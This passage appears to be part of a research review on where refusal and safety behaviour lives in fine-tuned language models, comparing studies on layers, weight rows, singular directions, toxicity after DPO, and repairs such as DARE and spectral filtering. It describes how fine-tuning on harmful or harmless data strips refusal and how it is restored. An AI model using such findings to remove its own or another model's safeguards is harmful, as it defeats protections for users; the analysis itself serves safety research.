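Both raised refusal of hate and crime requests in Llama-3.1-8B to between 82 and 95 per cent. The unedited model had refused 49 per cent of the hate requests. Zeroing random rows did not have this effect, even with the same number of rows in each layer. For hate requests, zeroing the rows chosen by LRP produced 81 per cent refusals, compared with 27 per cent for random rows. The choice of rows within each layer therefore mattered, not just the choice of layers.

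The edit raised over-refusal from 30 per cent to between 57 and 88 per cent on a harder set of harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones. The scores and the refusal classifier both respond to typical refusal openings, though the edited models also refused many harmful requests from a separate benchmark.

The two methods chose largely different rows. Of the rows in at least one method's top 1 per cent, only 3 to 6 per cent were in both. Eswar and colleagues conclude that refusal is redundant, meaning that many different sets of rows are each enough to produce it. They did not test whether any set is necessary.

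They also describe refusal as concentrated in the MLP blocks, because 78 per cent of the top rows chosen by LRP in Llama-3.1-8B were in the gate and up matrices. But those matrices contain two thirds of the model's rows, so the concentration is modest. As with the MLP transplants, much of their apparent importance comes from their size.

The study by Eswar and colleagues does not show whether size predicts causal importance for refusal. They measured size as the average absolute weight rather than the weight change, and they did not include this measure in the refusal test.

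### The final layer after harmless training

Guo and colleagues locate the loss of refusal at the output end of the model. They measured curvature, which is how sharply the probability of refusing harmful prompts responds to small changes in a block of weights. Safety training had reduced this curvature about a hundredfold in most layers. Further training on 100 harmless examples raised it 11.2-fold in the final layer's MLP down matrix, while it continued to fall in the middle layers. In a comparison model trained on science questions, the curvature for correct answers rose only 1.2-fold in the same matrix.

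Curvature measures sensitivity, so the 11.2-fold rise does not show that the matrix moved far. The loss of refusals may have caused part of the rise. If the probability of refusing is a logistic function of the margin, a fall from 99 to 50 per cent makes the slope of its logarithm 50 times as steep. Curvature depends on the square of that slope, so it rises 2,500-fold. A change anywhere in the model could have this effect. But the effect cannot be the whole explanation, because curvature fell in the middle layers.

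Guo and colleagues then used the residual stream after each layer to score refusal words and compliant words. In the damaged model, the scores for refusal words still rose through the late layers, but the scores for compliant words started rising earlier and ended higher. To test the cause, they copied activations from the safety-trained model into the damaged one at the position where the answer begins. The effect was larger at later layers. At the final layer, the copied activations restored 96.9 per cent of the refusal margin, and copying in the other direction made the safety-trained model's margin negative. They conclude that the final layer's computation is the main cause of the change.

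Replacing the residual stream after the last layer cannot show whether the final layer's weights caused the damage. That stream contains the combined output of every earlier layer, and only a rescaling and one matrix separate it from the scores for the first word, so replacing it should restore nearly the whole margin wherever the damage occurred. Restoring only the final layer's old weights would test this directly, since refusal should return only if the damaging change is there.

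Other results support the broader claim that the model can still recognise harmful requests. After the training on 100 harmless examples, ten safety examples brought unsafe answers back to zero. Starting the answer with a phrase such as "I'm sorry" reduced unsafe answers from 59.6 to 2.1 per cent in a Llama model trained on about 10,000 safety examples, and from 85.7 to 34.9 per cent in one trained on 256. The phrase adds no knowledge about harm, so much of that knowledge must have survived. But the phrase would help in the same way whether the damage was in a late layer or in an earlier layer, where it had weakened the refusal signal.

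### Early, middle or late layers?

Evidence for the early layers comes mainly from deleting whole layers. Zhao, Li and Sun (2025), in *SoK*, removed groups of consecutive layers from Llama-2-7B and recorded which layers were in groups whose removal stopped the model from refusing. Layer 2 was in such a group for about 76 per cent of prompts, and layers beyond 13 almost never were. This method is somewhat imprecise because, even if only layer 2 mattered, deleting layers 2 to 4 together would lead to layers 3 and 4 being recorded too.

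| Study | What the test used | Model | Where the effect was strongest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues | Deleted layers | Llama-2-7B | Layers 2 to 12, especially layer 2 |
| Zong and colleagues | Transplanted weights | Qwen pair | Layers 8 to 11 as a single MLP block, but the second half overall |
| Zong and colleagues | Transplanted weights | Llama pair | First half |
| Arora and colleagues | Selected weight changes | Llama-3.1-8B | Layers 8 to 15 |
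| Guo and colleagues | Curvature and copied activations | Llama-3.1-8B | Final layer |
| Eswar and colleagues, LRP | Zeroed rows | Llama-3.1-8B | Late layers |
| Eswar and colleagues, IG | Zeroed rows | Llama-3.1-8B | Early layers |

How important the early layers appear depends heavily on the intervention used to test them. Deleting a layer removes everything it learned in pre-training, so an early layer can matter greatly in that test even if safety training barely changed it. Zhao and colleagues also tried two other edits on the same model and the same kind of prompts. Disabling neurons associated with refusal had 27 times as much effect in layers 2 to 8 as in layers 22 to 28. Shifting the activations had only 1.2 times as much effect in the earlier layers as in the later ones.

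Even two activation-based tests can identify different depths. Lee and colleagues compared the depth at which copied activations restore refusal with the last layer that adds to the refusal direction. That last layer was deeper in two models and shallower in the other two. Activation tests and weight transplants sometimes agree. *Where Identity Lives* (2026) studied how models that handle images and text store people's identities. Activation tests pointed to layers 7 to 12, and transplanted MLP weights had the most effect in layers 8 to 15. The transplants were needed to show that these layers stored the information rather than just passing it on.

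The result also depends on the model. Zong and colleagues used the same procedure on both pairs, but the second half of the layers had more effect in one pair and the first half had more in the other. The pairs differ in both architecture and safety training, so this comparison cannot separate the effects of the two. Eswar and colleagues made a cleaner comparison by applying LRP to different models with the same prompts and edits. LRP pointed mainly to late layers in Llama-3.1-8B and early layers in Qwen3-8B.

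The effect of the type of fine-tuning is harder to assess. Zong and colleagues studied training that adds refusal, while Guo and colleagues studied harmless training that erodes it. Both accounts would be right if safety training creates refusal in the middle of a model and harmless training disrupts it near the end. This is a guess, because none of these studies restores or transplants the weights of the same layers after both kinds of training.

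The two studies that tested weight changes in Llama-3.1-8B agree fairly well. Layers 8 to 15 are in the first half of the model, where the transplants in the Llama pair also had most of their effect. But the two results may not be independent, because if Zong and colleagues used the pre-trained model as the partner, their transplants included the instruction-tuning changes that Arora and colleagues analysed. For this model, the evidence favours the first half over the final layer as the place where training created refusal, but there is little evidence for any narrower range.

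The scoring method alone can change where in a model the weights that control refusal appear to be. Eswar and colleagues used the same prompts, edit and refusal classifier to test LRP and IG on Llama-3.1-8B, but the two methods selected rows mostly from opposite ends of the model. Each set of rows was enough to produce refusals of hate and crime requests. A depth map based on one scoring method may therefore show where one sufficient set of weights lies, while another set works just as well at a different depth.

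## Do the largest changes and the causally important changes coincide?

The largest changes are sometimes the causally important ones. A few studies have measured both how much parts of a model changed and how much those parts affect its behaviour. The size of a part's change was a good guide to the part's effect in some studies and close to useless in others. Most of these studies concern behaviours other than refusal, and what counts as a part differs between them.

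### Resetting the layers of image classifiers

The earliest of these comparisons comes from image recognition. Zhang and colleagues reset the layers of a small digit-reading network one at a time and found that only the first was very sensitive. They also measured how far each layer had moved from its starting values, using the norm per parameter and the largest change in any entry. Neither distance was obviously related to the damage caused by resetting the layer. The damage dropped sharply after the first layer, whereas it should have shrunk gradually from layer to layer if training simply changed the lowest layers most.

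The finding of no clear link holds for the digit network, but in larger networks the answer depends on the measure and the training set-up. In VGG16, an older image classifier that the researchers trained on small colour photographs, the layers near the output could be reset with little effect. These layers had moved less than the others when measured by the norm per parameter, but a long way when measured by the largest entry. In ResNet50, a deeper classifier, the layers that mattered had moved slightly further than the rest, but this pattern became unclear when the researchers added weight decay and batch normalisation, two common training techniques.

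The harm from resetting several layers at once depended on which layers they were. In a deeper digit network, resetting all the layers above the first did serious harm, but resetting alternate layers, about half the network, did much less. Distance might still predict the damage from joint resets even if it fails to predict the damage from single ones, but Zhang and colleagues did not check this.

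Wider networks tolerated resets better, and networks of similar width tolerated them less well on a harder task. These networks were trained from random weights, whereas fine-tuning adjusts a model that already works, so the results may not carry over to refusal fine-tuning.

### Where refusal returns and where the update's energy lies

Lee and colleagues provide the closest comparison for refusal. In their activation patching test, they took six chat models that had lost their refusal, with 7 to 14 billion parameters, and ran each alongside its original on the same text. At one chosen layer, they replaced the damaged model's residual stream with the original's at every token of the prompt and every new token of the answer.

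Lee and colleagues found that refusal returned abruptly as they copied at deeper layers. In Llama-3.1-8B, copying at layer 12 restored refusal on at most 5 per cent of prompts, while copying at layer 15 restored it on 77 to 91 per cent, depending on the seed. They define the recovery depth as the shallowest tested layer at which copying produces at least half the refusal rate produced by copying at the last layer.

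This test on activations also gives information about weights, because after the copy, the layers above the chosen one receive exactly what they would receive if every layer up to that point had its old weights. The recovery depth therefore marks the smallest tested stack of lower layers whose restoration would bring back at least half of the refusal. With that stack restored, the changes above it are not enough to eliminate refusal, though they may add to the damage when the stack is not restored. The test does not show which layers within the stack matter.

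If the size of the weight changes tracked their role in causing the damage, the recovery depth, or how many layers one would have to restore, should shift when the update's energy does. When the number of harmful examples rose from 50 to 100, the depth containing three quarters of the update energy increased in the four models mentioned earlier, but the mean recovery depth stayed the same in all six. In Llama-3.1-8B, it was layer 17 of 32 both times.

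This evidence has two weaknesses. First, the experiment could have missed a small shift, because Lee and colleagues tested only eight layers per model, three to five layers apart, and the three Llama runs with 100 examples varied by about three layers around their mean. Second, the mismatch with energy covers only one doubling of the data, and the recovery depth does move over a wider range of training. With five harmful examples it was layer 12 in the Llama model, and in all six models it was deeper at 100 examples than at the smallest number that removed refusal.

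The updates aligned with the original model's refusal direction 2.1 to 2.5 times as strongly as with a random direction. But because the residual stream has several thousand dimensions, well under 1 per cent of the update lay along the refusal direction.

### Removing the largest singular directions

The total size of an update was a poor guide to how much refusal the model lost. The two Llama-3.1-8B updates with average norms of about 0.23 and 0.61 both left refusal at 2 per cent or less. However, the refusal rate may not reflect a difference in the margin. Removing part of the update is more informative, because refusal can then rise.

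Lee and colleagues did this with singular directions, and some of their results are good evidence that the largest changes are causally important. They removed the two strongest directions from the update to each matrix. In four models, trained with LoRA on the attention matrices only for three passes over the data, refusal returned to between 76 and 100 per cent in every run that had lost it. Removing two random directions never brought it above 26 per cent. Averaged over 12 runs, the repaired models refused 94.0 per cent of the prompts in AdvBench, a standard set of harmful requests, compared with 95.5 per cent for the original models. They refused fewer than 1 per cent of harmless prompts. Recovery was less complete on two other sets of harmful requests, where the repaired models refused about 81 and 82 per cent, compared with 88 and 94 per cent for the originals.

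The random control was not matched for energy. In runs of this kind on the Llama model, the two strongest directions held about 69 per cent of the energy when all 100 training examples were harmful, while two directions picked at random from the same 16 would hold 12.5 per cent on average.

Another control by Lee and colleagues suggests that, in this regime, the largest directions mattered more than their energy alone would explain. When they shrank the whole update to less than a fifth of its norm while keeping its direction, refusal in the same kind of run returned to only 28 to 70 per cent. Removing the two strongest directions leaves more than half of the norm (the square root of 0.31 is 0.56), yet it restored refusal to at least 76 per cent. The update did less damage without those two directions, even though more of its norm remained.

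Removing the top two directions restored less of the original refusal rate after ordinary changes in training. When Lee and colleagues put adapters on all seven matrix types in each layer of the Llama model, it restored 74 per cent instead of 99 per cent, and longer training lowered the figure further. The table gives their averages over three seeds, except for the fourth column, which is estimated from the second and third.

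| Passes over the data | Average norm of the update | Energy in the top two directions | Norm left after removing them | Refusal after removing them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 50% | 0.14 | 85% |
| 2 | 0.32 | 55% | 0.22 | 79% |
| 3 | 0.47 | 59% | 0.30 | 71% |
| 5 | 0.61 | 60% | 0.39 | 41% |
| 8 | 0.70 | 61% | 0.44 | 34% |

The top two directions held a growing share of the update's energy, but removing them restored less and less refusal. This is likely because the rest of the update also grew, roughly tripling in absolute size. By the end, it could suppress most refusals without the top two directions.

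That explanation still relies on size, which does not explain everything here. The update with a norm of 0.23 had only 15 per cent of its energy in the top two directions, so removing them leaves a norm of about 0.21. This is almost exactly what remains after two passes in the table, which concerns the same model. Refusal came back to 79 per cent in the table but stayed at zero with the 0.23 update. The two updates came from different kinds of training, and an average over matrices does not show where in the model each change lay. Even so, no other comparison separates size from effect as clearly for refusal itself.

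One also could not tell from the distribution of energy how many directions to remove. In nine further runs, Lee and colleagues mixed harmful examples with ordinary instructions and looked for the smallest number of top directions whose removal restored at least 80 per cent of the original refusal rate. They had to remove one direction in two runs, two directions in six runs and four directions in one run, although the top two directions held 65 to 67 per cent of the energy in all nine.

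### Equal energy with unequal effects

Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct*, compared parts of an update that had the same energy. They started from the weight change that had turned a base model into a chat model, or into a version they had tuned for safety, and ranked its singular directions by strength. They then fine-tuned the resulting model further, either on 20,000 mathematics problems or on 4,000 harmful examples. From this new update Δ they kept only the part that lay in the k strongest directions of the earlier one. Writing P for the projection onto those directions, the share of the energy that survives is

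energy kept = ‖PΔ‖_F² / ‖Δ‖_F²

As controls, they used k directions picked at random from the earlier update, and k directions from a random matrix.

The energy kept rose in proportion to k and was the same for all three choices and for both the mathematics update and the harmful one. A map of update energy would therefore have given no reason to prefer one part over another. But their effects on behaviour differed. The part of the mathematics update in the strongest directions raised accuracy more than the controls did, and the corresponding part of the harmful update made the answers more harmful. Ponkshe and colleagues conclude that these directions are sensitive in general and have no special connection with safety.

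The differences were small. With three quarters of the directions kept, the harmful update gave a 1-billion-parameter Llama model a harmfulness score of 3.66 on a scale from 1 to 5, compared with 3.55 and 3.56 for the controls. The model had scored 2.80 before this training and 4.07 with the full update. In a small Qwen model, the strongest directions gave 1.90, between the controls' 1.92 and 1.83. A harmfulness score is also an indirect measure of refusal.

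Removing directions gave a similar result. In a model trained on a mixture of mathematics and harmful examples, removing the strongest directions lowered accuracy faster than removing random ones, but harmfulness fell at about the same rate either way. So even the directions with an unusually large effect did not separate the harmful change from the useful one.

This result still depends partly on a ranking by size. The energy of the new update did not indicate which part of it mattered, but the directions came from ranking an earlier update, from alignment training, by size. Later changes had somewhat more effect along the directions in which alignment training had moved the weights most. In terms of the first-order formula, the earlier ranking seems to have selected directions with steeper slopes.

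### Uniform change and concentrated behaviour

*Correctness vs Efficiency* (Zheng, Chambon and colleagues, 2026) found a sharper contrast in models that write code. Zheng and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train two versions of a 32-billion-parameter model from the same starting point. For one version, a program had to pass every test to earn the reward. For the other, the reward ignored the tests with large inputs, and that version more often wrote programs that ran out of time or memory. They then examined the difference between the two sets of weights.

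The weight difference was spread almost evenly across layers. Layers 2 to 63 each held close to 1.56 per cent of the squared difference, which is the share each of the 64 layers would hold if all contributed equally. The difference was also spread out within layers, where the ten strongest singular directions held only 10 to 19 per cent of the energy.

The researchers swapped blocks of layers between the two versions, in both directions. Layers 24 to 31 make up an eighth of the network and hold about an eighth of the squared difference, but they accounted for roughly half of the change in time-outs. Layers 16 to 47 accounted for all of it. The first and last quarters of the network had almost no effect, although together they hold nearly half of the squared difference. The hybrids still solved between 32.8 and 37.4 per cent of the problems, so the swaps had not broken the model.

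Ranking layers by the size of their weight changes would have put the right region, layers 24 to 36, near the top, because those layers had changed slightly more than average. But the margin was so small that few people would have drawn a conclusion from it, and the ranking would not have shown that some layers had several times as much effect per unit of change as others. This example covers a single behaviour, and it compares two trained versions rather than a model before and after training.

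*Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* (Li, Sen and colleagues, 2026) reports a related mismatch in activations. The researchers fine-tuned four language models, the largest with 7 billion parameters, on sentiment classification, question answering and translation. For each layer, they compared how much the attention patterns had changed with the estimated causal importance of the layer's connections. The important connections were concentrated in a few layers, and these were often not the layers whose attention had changed most. The researchers describe attention change and causal importance as only weakly correlated.

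Their result is only indirect evidence about weight changes, because a layer's attention patterns also depend on its inputs. Their importance score also includes what a connection already did after pre-training, so it may not match how much fine-tuning changed that connection.

### Cases where size was a good guide

An image generator provides the clearest case on the other side. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *"Lazy" Layers to Make Fine-Tuned Diffusion Models More Traceable*, fine-tuned a model that produced pictures of cats so that it would produce dogs. Every layer was free to change, but only a few changed much. They ranked the layers by the norm of their change and called the top 50 (about 23 per cent) "busy" and the other 170 "lazy".

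Copying the busy layers into the original model brought its pictures most of the way to those of the fine-tuned model. By a standard measure of how closely generated pictures resemble real ones, they were about 70 per cent better than the original model's. Copying the 170 lazy layers changed the output little. Since the two groups together make up the whole update, copying only the lazy layers is equivalent to restoring the busy ones in the fine-tuned model. Both transplantation and restoration therefore indicate that the busy layers carried the new behaviour here. Liu and colleagues did not test a random group of 50 layers. They also used the plain norm, which favours layers with many weights, so the busy group may have contained more than 23 per cent of the model's weights.

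The size of a weight change was also a good guide to its importance in *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know*, where Park, Meyerson and colleagues (2026) trained models to judge whether they could answer a question correctly. In a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, they ranked individual weights by how far each had moved, then added the changes to the original model, starting with the largest. The largest 10 per cent raised the score for self-knowledge from 0.20 to 0.75, about three quarters of the full improvement. The smallest half added almost nothing.

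Part of that result follows from arithmetic. The training method builds its update from averaged random noise, so the changes should roughly follow a bell curve. On a bell curve, the largest 10 per cent of changes hold about 44 per cent of the energy (the sum of squared changes), and the smallest half hold about 7 per cent. The large changes would therefore have had a big advantage even if size had no other connection with usefulness.

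*LOFIT* (Yin, Ye and Durrett, 2024) uses size to decide which parts of a model to train. The method leaves the original weights unchanged and learns factors that scale the output of each attention head. It then picks the heads with the largest factors, about 3 per cent of the total, and trains a small offset for each. The table compares the accuracy after this final step for several ways of choosing the heads, averaged over three models and three tasks.

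| How the heads were chosen | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Largest learned scaling factors | 73.4 |
| Accuracy of a classifier reading each head's activations | 71.9 |
| Largest learned offsets | 69.9 |
| At random | 69.4 |

Ranking by the scaling factors gained four points over a random choice, but ranking by the offsets gained almost nothing. In the largest model, Llama 2-13B, the offset ranking scored 67.4, against 70.7 for a random choice. Both rankings use learned size, so the choice of quantity to measure mattered more here than the decision to rank by size. The test also differs from restoration because it shows where further training works well, not which change produced an existing behaviour.

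### What may separate the two groups

The two cases differ most obviously in how unevenly the change was spread across layers. In the image generator, most layers hardly changed, so little outside the few that did could have produced the dogs. In the programming model, each layer changed about equally, so any difference in effect had to come from how sensitive the model was to changes in each layer. A map of change sizes is likely to be more useful when a few components hold nearly all of the change's energy. One can check for this concentration from the weights alone, before running any causal test.

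It may also matter whether training puts a price on size. Yin and colleagues added a penalty to the training loss that grows with the sum of the absolute values of the scaling factors:

loss = task loss + λ Σ |aᵢ|

Moving a factor away from zero by a small amount adds a penalty of λ times that amount to the training loss. The move lowers the total loss only if the slope of the task loss with respect to that factor is steeper than λ, so factors that do little for the task tend to stay near zero. A large factor is therefore evidence that it is useful for the task. Ordinary fine-tuning with Adam has no such penalty. The weight decay in AdamW is a different penalty, because it applies to the size of the weights and not to their distance from the old values.

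Unlike the matrices of a chat model, the scaling factors are also directly comparable with one another, because every head in a model has the same number of them and each one multiplies an existing signal. Yin and colleagues suggest that scaling factors also work better than offsets because a factor can only strengthen or weaken something the head already does, which may keep the selection step from overfitting a small training set.

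In the image generator and the self-knowledge study, the training targeted the behaviour that was tested. The size of a weight change is probably a less reliable guide to its causal importance when refusal erodes as a side effect of training on another task, though the mixed runs by Lee and colleagues do not fit this neatly. When only 5 of 100 training examples were harmful and most were ordinary instructions, the Llama model's refusal rate still fell to 10 per cent or less. The large directions carried this damage, since removing the strongest one or two brought back at least 80 per cent of the original rate.

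Those directions also seem to have contributed to performance on the ordinary task. Across the nine mixed runs, the repaired models kept on average 98 per cent of the improvement in the probability they gave to reference answers, but only 28 per cent of the improvement in how closely their own answers matched the wording of the references. If the largest directions change how a model begins and phrases its answers, they could easily affect both refusals and ordinary answers. Size would then help identify the directions that affect refusal, even though those directions would not be specific to it.

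All of these explanations come from comparing studies that differ in many ways. For example, nobody has yet trained the same model with and without a penalty on the size of weight changes, then checked how well ranking the changes by size predicts the return of refusal.

### How often do the two disagree?

The closest result to a correlation for refusal comes from *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?* (2026). Researchers edited models' weights along one direction to change a behaviour, then fine-tuned the models. The correlation between how far fine-tuning reversed the edit and how much of the old behaviour returned was 0.23 across 20 runs, which is not statistically significant (p = 0.32). With so few runs, the true value could plausibly lie anywhere between about −0.24 and 0.61, so the result is compatible with no relation or a fairly strong one.

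In the runs where the edit had suppressed refusal, 69 per cent of the behaviour returned although fine-tuning had reversed almost none of the edit (a score of 0.010). The behaviour must therefore have returned mainly through some other change to the weights. Across the study, fine-tuning moved the weights 2.9 times as far along the edited direction as along a random one, but nearly at right angles to the change that would have undone the edit. Someone who looked only at the amount of movement could easily have concluded that fine-tuning was reversing the edit.

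This correlation has one data point per run, and it measures the reversal of an earlier edit rather than the total size of a change. Answering the question for refusal requires two numbers for each component of a model: how far its weights moved, and how much refusal changes when they are restored to their original values. No published study seems to report the correlation between them. Arora and colleagues selected weight changes by their effect on refusal, but their result does not show how far the selected weights had moved. Lee and colleagues mapped the update's energy by depth, but their copying test corresponds to restoring whole stacks of layers rather than single layers.

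We therefore don't know how often the largest changes are not the important ones. The claim that this happens often may well be true, but on current evidence it could happen in a tenth of fine-tuned models or in nine tenths.

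## Can many small changes matter more than the few largest?

Many small weight changes can matter more than the few largest if most of them push the refusal margin the same way. If they push it in random directions, they nearly cancel out. Experiments on other behaviours have found both cases, but there is less evidence on refusal itself.

### How small effects add up

Suppose fine-tuning makes one large change that lowers the margin by 0.2 and 10,000 small changes that lower it by 0.0001 each. Together the small changes lower it by 1.0, five times as much as the large one. If each small change were independently as likely to raise the margin as to lower it, their sum would typically be only about 0.01 (0.0001 times the square root of 10,000). If 60 per cent lowered the margin and 40 per cent raised it, together they would lower it by 0.2, as much as the large change.

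If the margin is equally sensitive to all these weights, the large change is 2,000 times as big as each small one. It holds 99.75 per cent of the update energy but has only a sixth of the total effect, so a map of change sizes would overstate its importance. Lowering the margin by 1.0 through a single weight also takes 10,000 times as much energy as spreading the change evenly over 10,000 equally sensitive weights.

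Each training step moves the weights in directions that make the training answers more likely. If those answers are refusals, the small changes should mostly affect refusal in the same direction. There is no such reason to expect this when the model is trained on solutions to maths problems, although the effects on maths and refusal may still overlap.

### Toxicity after preference training

The best-studied safety case is about toxicity, not refusal. In these experiments, models continue a piece of text and a classifier scores how offensive the continuation is, so the models never have to decline anything.

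Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, used DPO to train GPT-2 medium, a small older model, to prefer inoffensive continuations. Its toxicity score fell from 0.453 to 0.208, yet its weights hardly changed. They had already identified "toxic neurons", MLP neurons whose output makes offensive words more likely. Training barely changed these neurons' own weights but made them less active. Tiny changes to many neurons in earlier layers together shifted the residual stream away from the patterns that activate the toxic neurons.

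On this account, toxicity fell mainly because the toxic neurons were less active. To check this, the researchers made a few of them easier to activate, and toxicity returned to its old level. This confirms that the neurons still worked after training, but that could also be true if training had lowered toxicity mostly by other means.

Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024), in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, tested the account more directly in four models. Their team included the first author of the earlier study. In each original model, they set the 256 most toxic neurons to their average activations after DPO. This reduced toxicity only 2.5 to 24 per cent as much as DPO did, depending on the model.

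| Toxicity score | GPT-2 medium | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-2-2B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.545 | 0.496 | 0.488 | 0.507 |
| With 256 toxic neurons patched | 0.465 | 0.488 | 0.482 | 0.455 |
| With all four groups patched | 0.139 | 0.278 | 0.260 | 0.138 |
| After DPO | 0.210 | 0.241 | 0.245 | 0.191 |

The toxic neurons had an unusually large effect for their number. In Llama-3.1-8B, they make up about 0.06 per cent of the MLP neurons but produced 3 per cent of the fall. Most of the fall must still have come from elsewhere.

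Yang and colleagues found that the rest of the fall in toxicity came from small activation shifts across all the MLP neurons. After training, 52 to 58 per cent of neurons contributed less to toxicity, and the others contributed more. They divided the neurons that contributed less into four groups, according to whether a neuron's output pattern points towards or away from toxicity and whether its activation was positive or negative before training. The dampened toxic neurons of the earlier account belong to only one of these groups. Patching all four groups produced 85 to 121 per cent of the fall, while patching the neurons that contributed more raised toxicity in every model.

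The close match with DPO is partly due to how the neurons were selected. The four groups contain about half of all MLP neurons, chosen because they had moved in the helpful direction, whereas DPO also shifts the other half. The separate effects also don't sum to the total effect. In GPT-2 medium, patching the helpful neurons lowered toxicity by 0.406 and patching the others raised it by 0.308, which would give a net fall of about 0.10, but the actual fall was 0.335. Interactions between neurons, or changes outside the MLP blocks, presumably explain the difference.

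A further experiment gives clearer evidence that it matters whether changes agree in direction. Yang and colleagues adjusted the activations of 55 per cent of the neurons by 1 per cent each, always in the direction that should reduce toxicity. This lowered Mistral-7B's toxicity score to 0.125, a larger reduction than DPO achieved, even though DPO shifted activations by about 17 per cent on average. The quality of ordinary text fell slightly on one of two measures.

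Because Yang and colleagues patched activations, their results don't show which weight changes lowered toxicity. Both studies report that the weight changes were small and widespread. Neither tested whether the largest 1 per cent of them would have been enough to lower toxicity.

### Dropping most changes at random

Other experiments seem to show that most small changes are disposable. The best known concern DARE, a method that Yu, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Language Models are Super Mario*, applied to models fine-tuned for following instructions, mathematics or coding. DARE has two steps:

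1. Set a random share p of the weight changes to zero.
2. Multiply the remaining changes by 1/(1 − p).

When p is 0.9, for example, a tenth of the changes remain and become ten times as large. Task scores hardly fell at this setting. A 70-billion-parameter maths model still performed well with 99 per cent of its changes dropped, but the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions did not.

Multiplying the remaining changes by ten makes up for the missing ones, so the result does not show that the other 90 per cent did nothing. Without the multiplication, dropping even 30 or 40 per cent of the changes noticeably lowered performance. In the example at the start of this section, dropping nine tenths of the small changes leaves about 1,000 of them, with a combined effect of 0.1. Multiplying by ten brings the effect back to 1.0, give or take 0.03. The single large change would disappear nine times out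 of ten, and otherwise have ten times its original effect. DARE therefore works well when a behaviour depends on many small changes that push in the same direction, and badly when it depends on one large change.

Yu and colleagues also tried keeping only the largest changes. This usually did worse than DARE, especially when they dropped a large share of the changes, and they attribute the difference to the lost contributions of the small changes. The comparison is slightly uneven because, unlike DARE, this method did not scale up the remaining changes to make up for the missing ones. Adding that step made the results much worse. With 70 per cent of the changes dropped, it lowered a 7-billion-parameter model's score on a maths test from 46.7 to 0.4.

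DARE can fail when the weight changes are larger. In most models Yu and colleagues studied, fine-tuning had moved weights by less than 0.002. When they measured one coding model's changes from a more distant ancestor, many of them exceeded 0.01, and dropping only 10 per cent of the changes reduced the model's coding score from 63 to zero.

Wu, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Separate the Wheat from the Chaff*, later applied DARE to models that had become less safe. Fine-tuning a Llama-2 chat model on harmless data had lowered its average safety score by about 20 points for maths data and 30 for coding data. Randomly dropping weight changes with DARE preserved this damage along with the new skill. The safety score went from 80.1 to 80.2 for the maths model and from 70.0 to 70.2 for the coding model.

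The damage therefore probably doesn't depend on a handful of individual weights, but it could still depend on the largest 1 per cent of the changes. In a model of this size, that is about 70 million weights, enough that dropping changes at random and rescaling the rest would also preserve their combined effect.

Wu and colleagues had much more success when they chose which changes to undo. They picked changes that pointed against a reference safety update and affected weights to which refusals were sensitive, without ranking them by size. After they undid these changes, the maths model's safety score rose to 99.6 and its maths score hardly changed. Their method also adjusts the remaining changes to protect task performance, so the gain may not come entirely from undoing the selected ones.

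### Discarding the weak singular directions

In *Spectral Unforgetting*, Abro and Tahir (2026) remove the part of an update that looks like noise. They fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model and a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on harmless tasks, then split each matrix's update into singular directions. The singular values of a matrix of independent random numbers should all fall below a limit that depends on the matrix's shape and the size of the numbers. A direction whose singular value is well above that limit is unlikely to be noise. Their method keeps the directions above a slightly stricter threshold (about 2.9 times the median singular value for a square matrix) and discards the rest.

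In one MLP matrix of the Llama model, the repair kept 30 of 3,072 directions. Abro and Tahir report that 31 per cent of the update's norm remained in one fine-tuned model and 19 per cent in another, so the discarded directions had held about 90 and 97 per cent of the update energy. Even so, the repaired versions of 14 fine-tuned models kept on average 97 per cent of their accuracy on the task they had trained for, which suggests that the task did not depend on most of the update.

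The same part of the update seemed to matter for refusal. The table gives percentages for the original, fine-tuned and repaired models, in that order.

| Model and training task | Refusal of harmful prompts | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen, pronoun puzzles | 96.0, 81.0, 94.5 | 2.8, 0.8, 1.2 |
| Qwen, ranking answers | 97.0, 100.0, 97.0 | 2.8, 15.6, 4.0 |
| Qwen, medical questions | 95.0, 99.5, 91.5 | 2.0, 4.4, 1.2 |
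| Llama, pronoun puzzles | 88.0, 75.5, 84.0 | 8.0, 3.6, 5.6 |
| Llama, ranking answers | 87.5, 84.5, 87.5 | 7.6, 4.4, 6.8 |
| Llama, medical questions | 87.5, 79.0, 84.0 | 7.6, 4.0, 5.2 |

In every row, both rates ended up closer to the original model's, whether fine-tuning had raised or lowered them. The smallest differences mean little, since the unaltered Qwen model's refusal rate varied from 95 to 97 per cent.

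The repair may restore refusal simply because it undoes most of the update. Shrinking the whole update to the same norm might have worked just as well, but Abro and Tahir report no such control for refusal.

If the weak directions did cause the changes in refusal, they were probably not pure noise. Chen and colleagues found that random changes of about 0.01 per weight left the safety score of another Qwen model intact, and fine-tuning usually moves weights less than that. The singular values of the discarded part closely matched those of a random matrix, but singular values don't show where the directions point. Three thousand weak directions could each lower the refusal margin slightly and together lower it a lot.

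*Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* found that removing the two strongest directions after training on harmful examples brought refusal back. This is almost the reverse of the result above, where refusal came back after training on a harmless task when only the strongest directions were kept. The strongest directions may mainly carry what the training was meant to teach, which was compliance in the first case and the harmless task in the second. The training methods also differed, because the harmful training used rank-16 adapters, whose updates lack the thousands of weak directions that full fine-tuning produces.

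### What a map of the largest 1 per cent misses

These findings are compatible because small changes that form a consistent pattern across a matrix together produce a strong direction, which Abro and Tahir's method keeps. Small changes with random signs produce only weak directions.

In one comparison, they reduced the update of the Qwen model trained on pronoun puzzles to about half its norm in three ways. Keeping only the largest entries preserved 16 per cent of the gain in accuracy on the puzzles, shrinking every entry equally preserved 84 per cent, and keeping the strongest singular directions preserved 98 per cent. Keeping only the largest entries does not always do so badly, since all three methods preserved nearly the full gain in the Llama model trained on medical questions.

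A map of the largest 1 per cent of entries can therefore mislead in different ways:

- If many small changes agree, the map misses most of their effect. In the example with 10,001 weights, the top 1 per cent holds nearly all the update energy but less than a fifth of the effect on the margin.
- If the small changes cancel out, the map leaves out little that matters for the behaviour under study. The omitted changes may still affect another behaviour, as the results on refusal after harmless training suggest.
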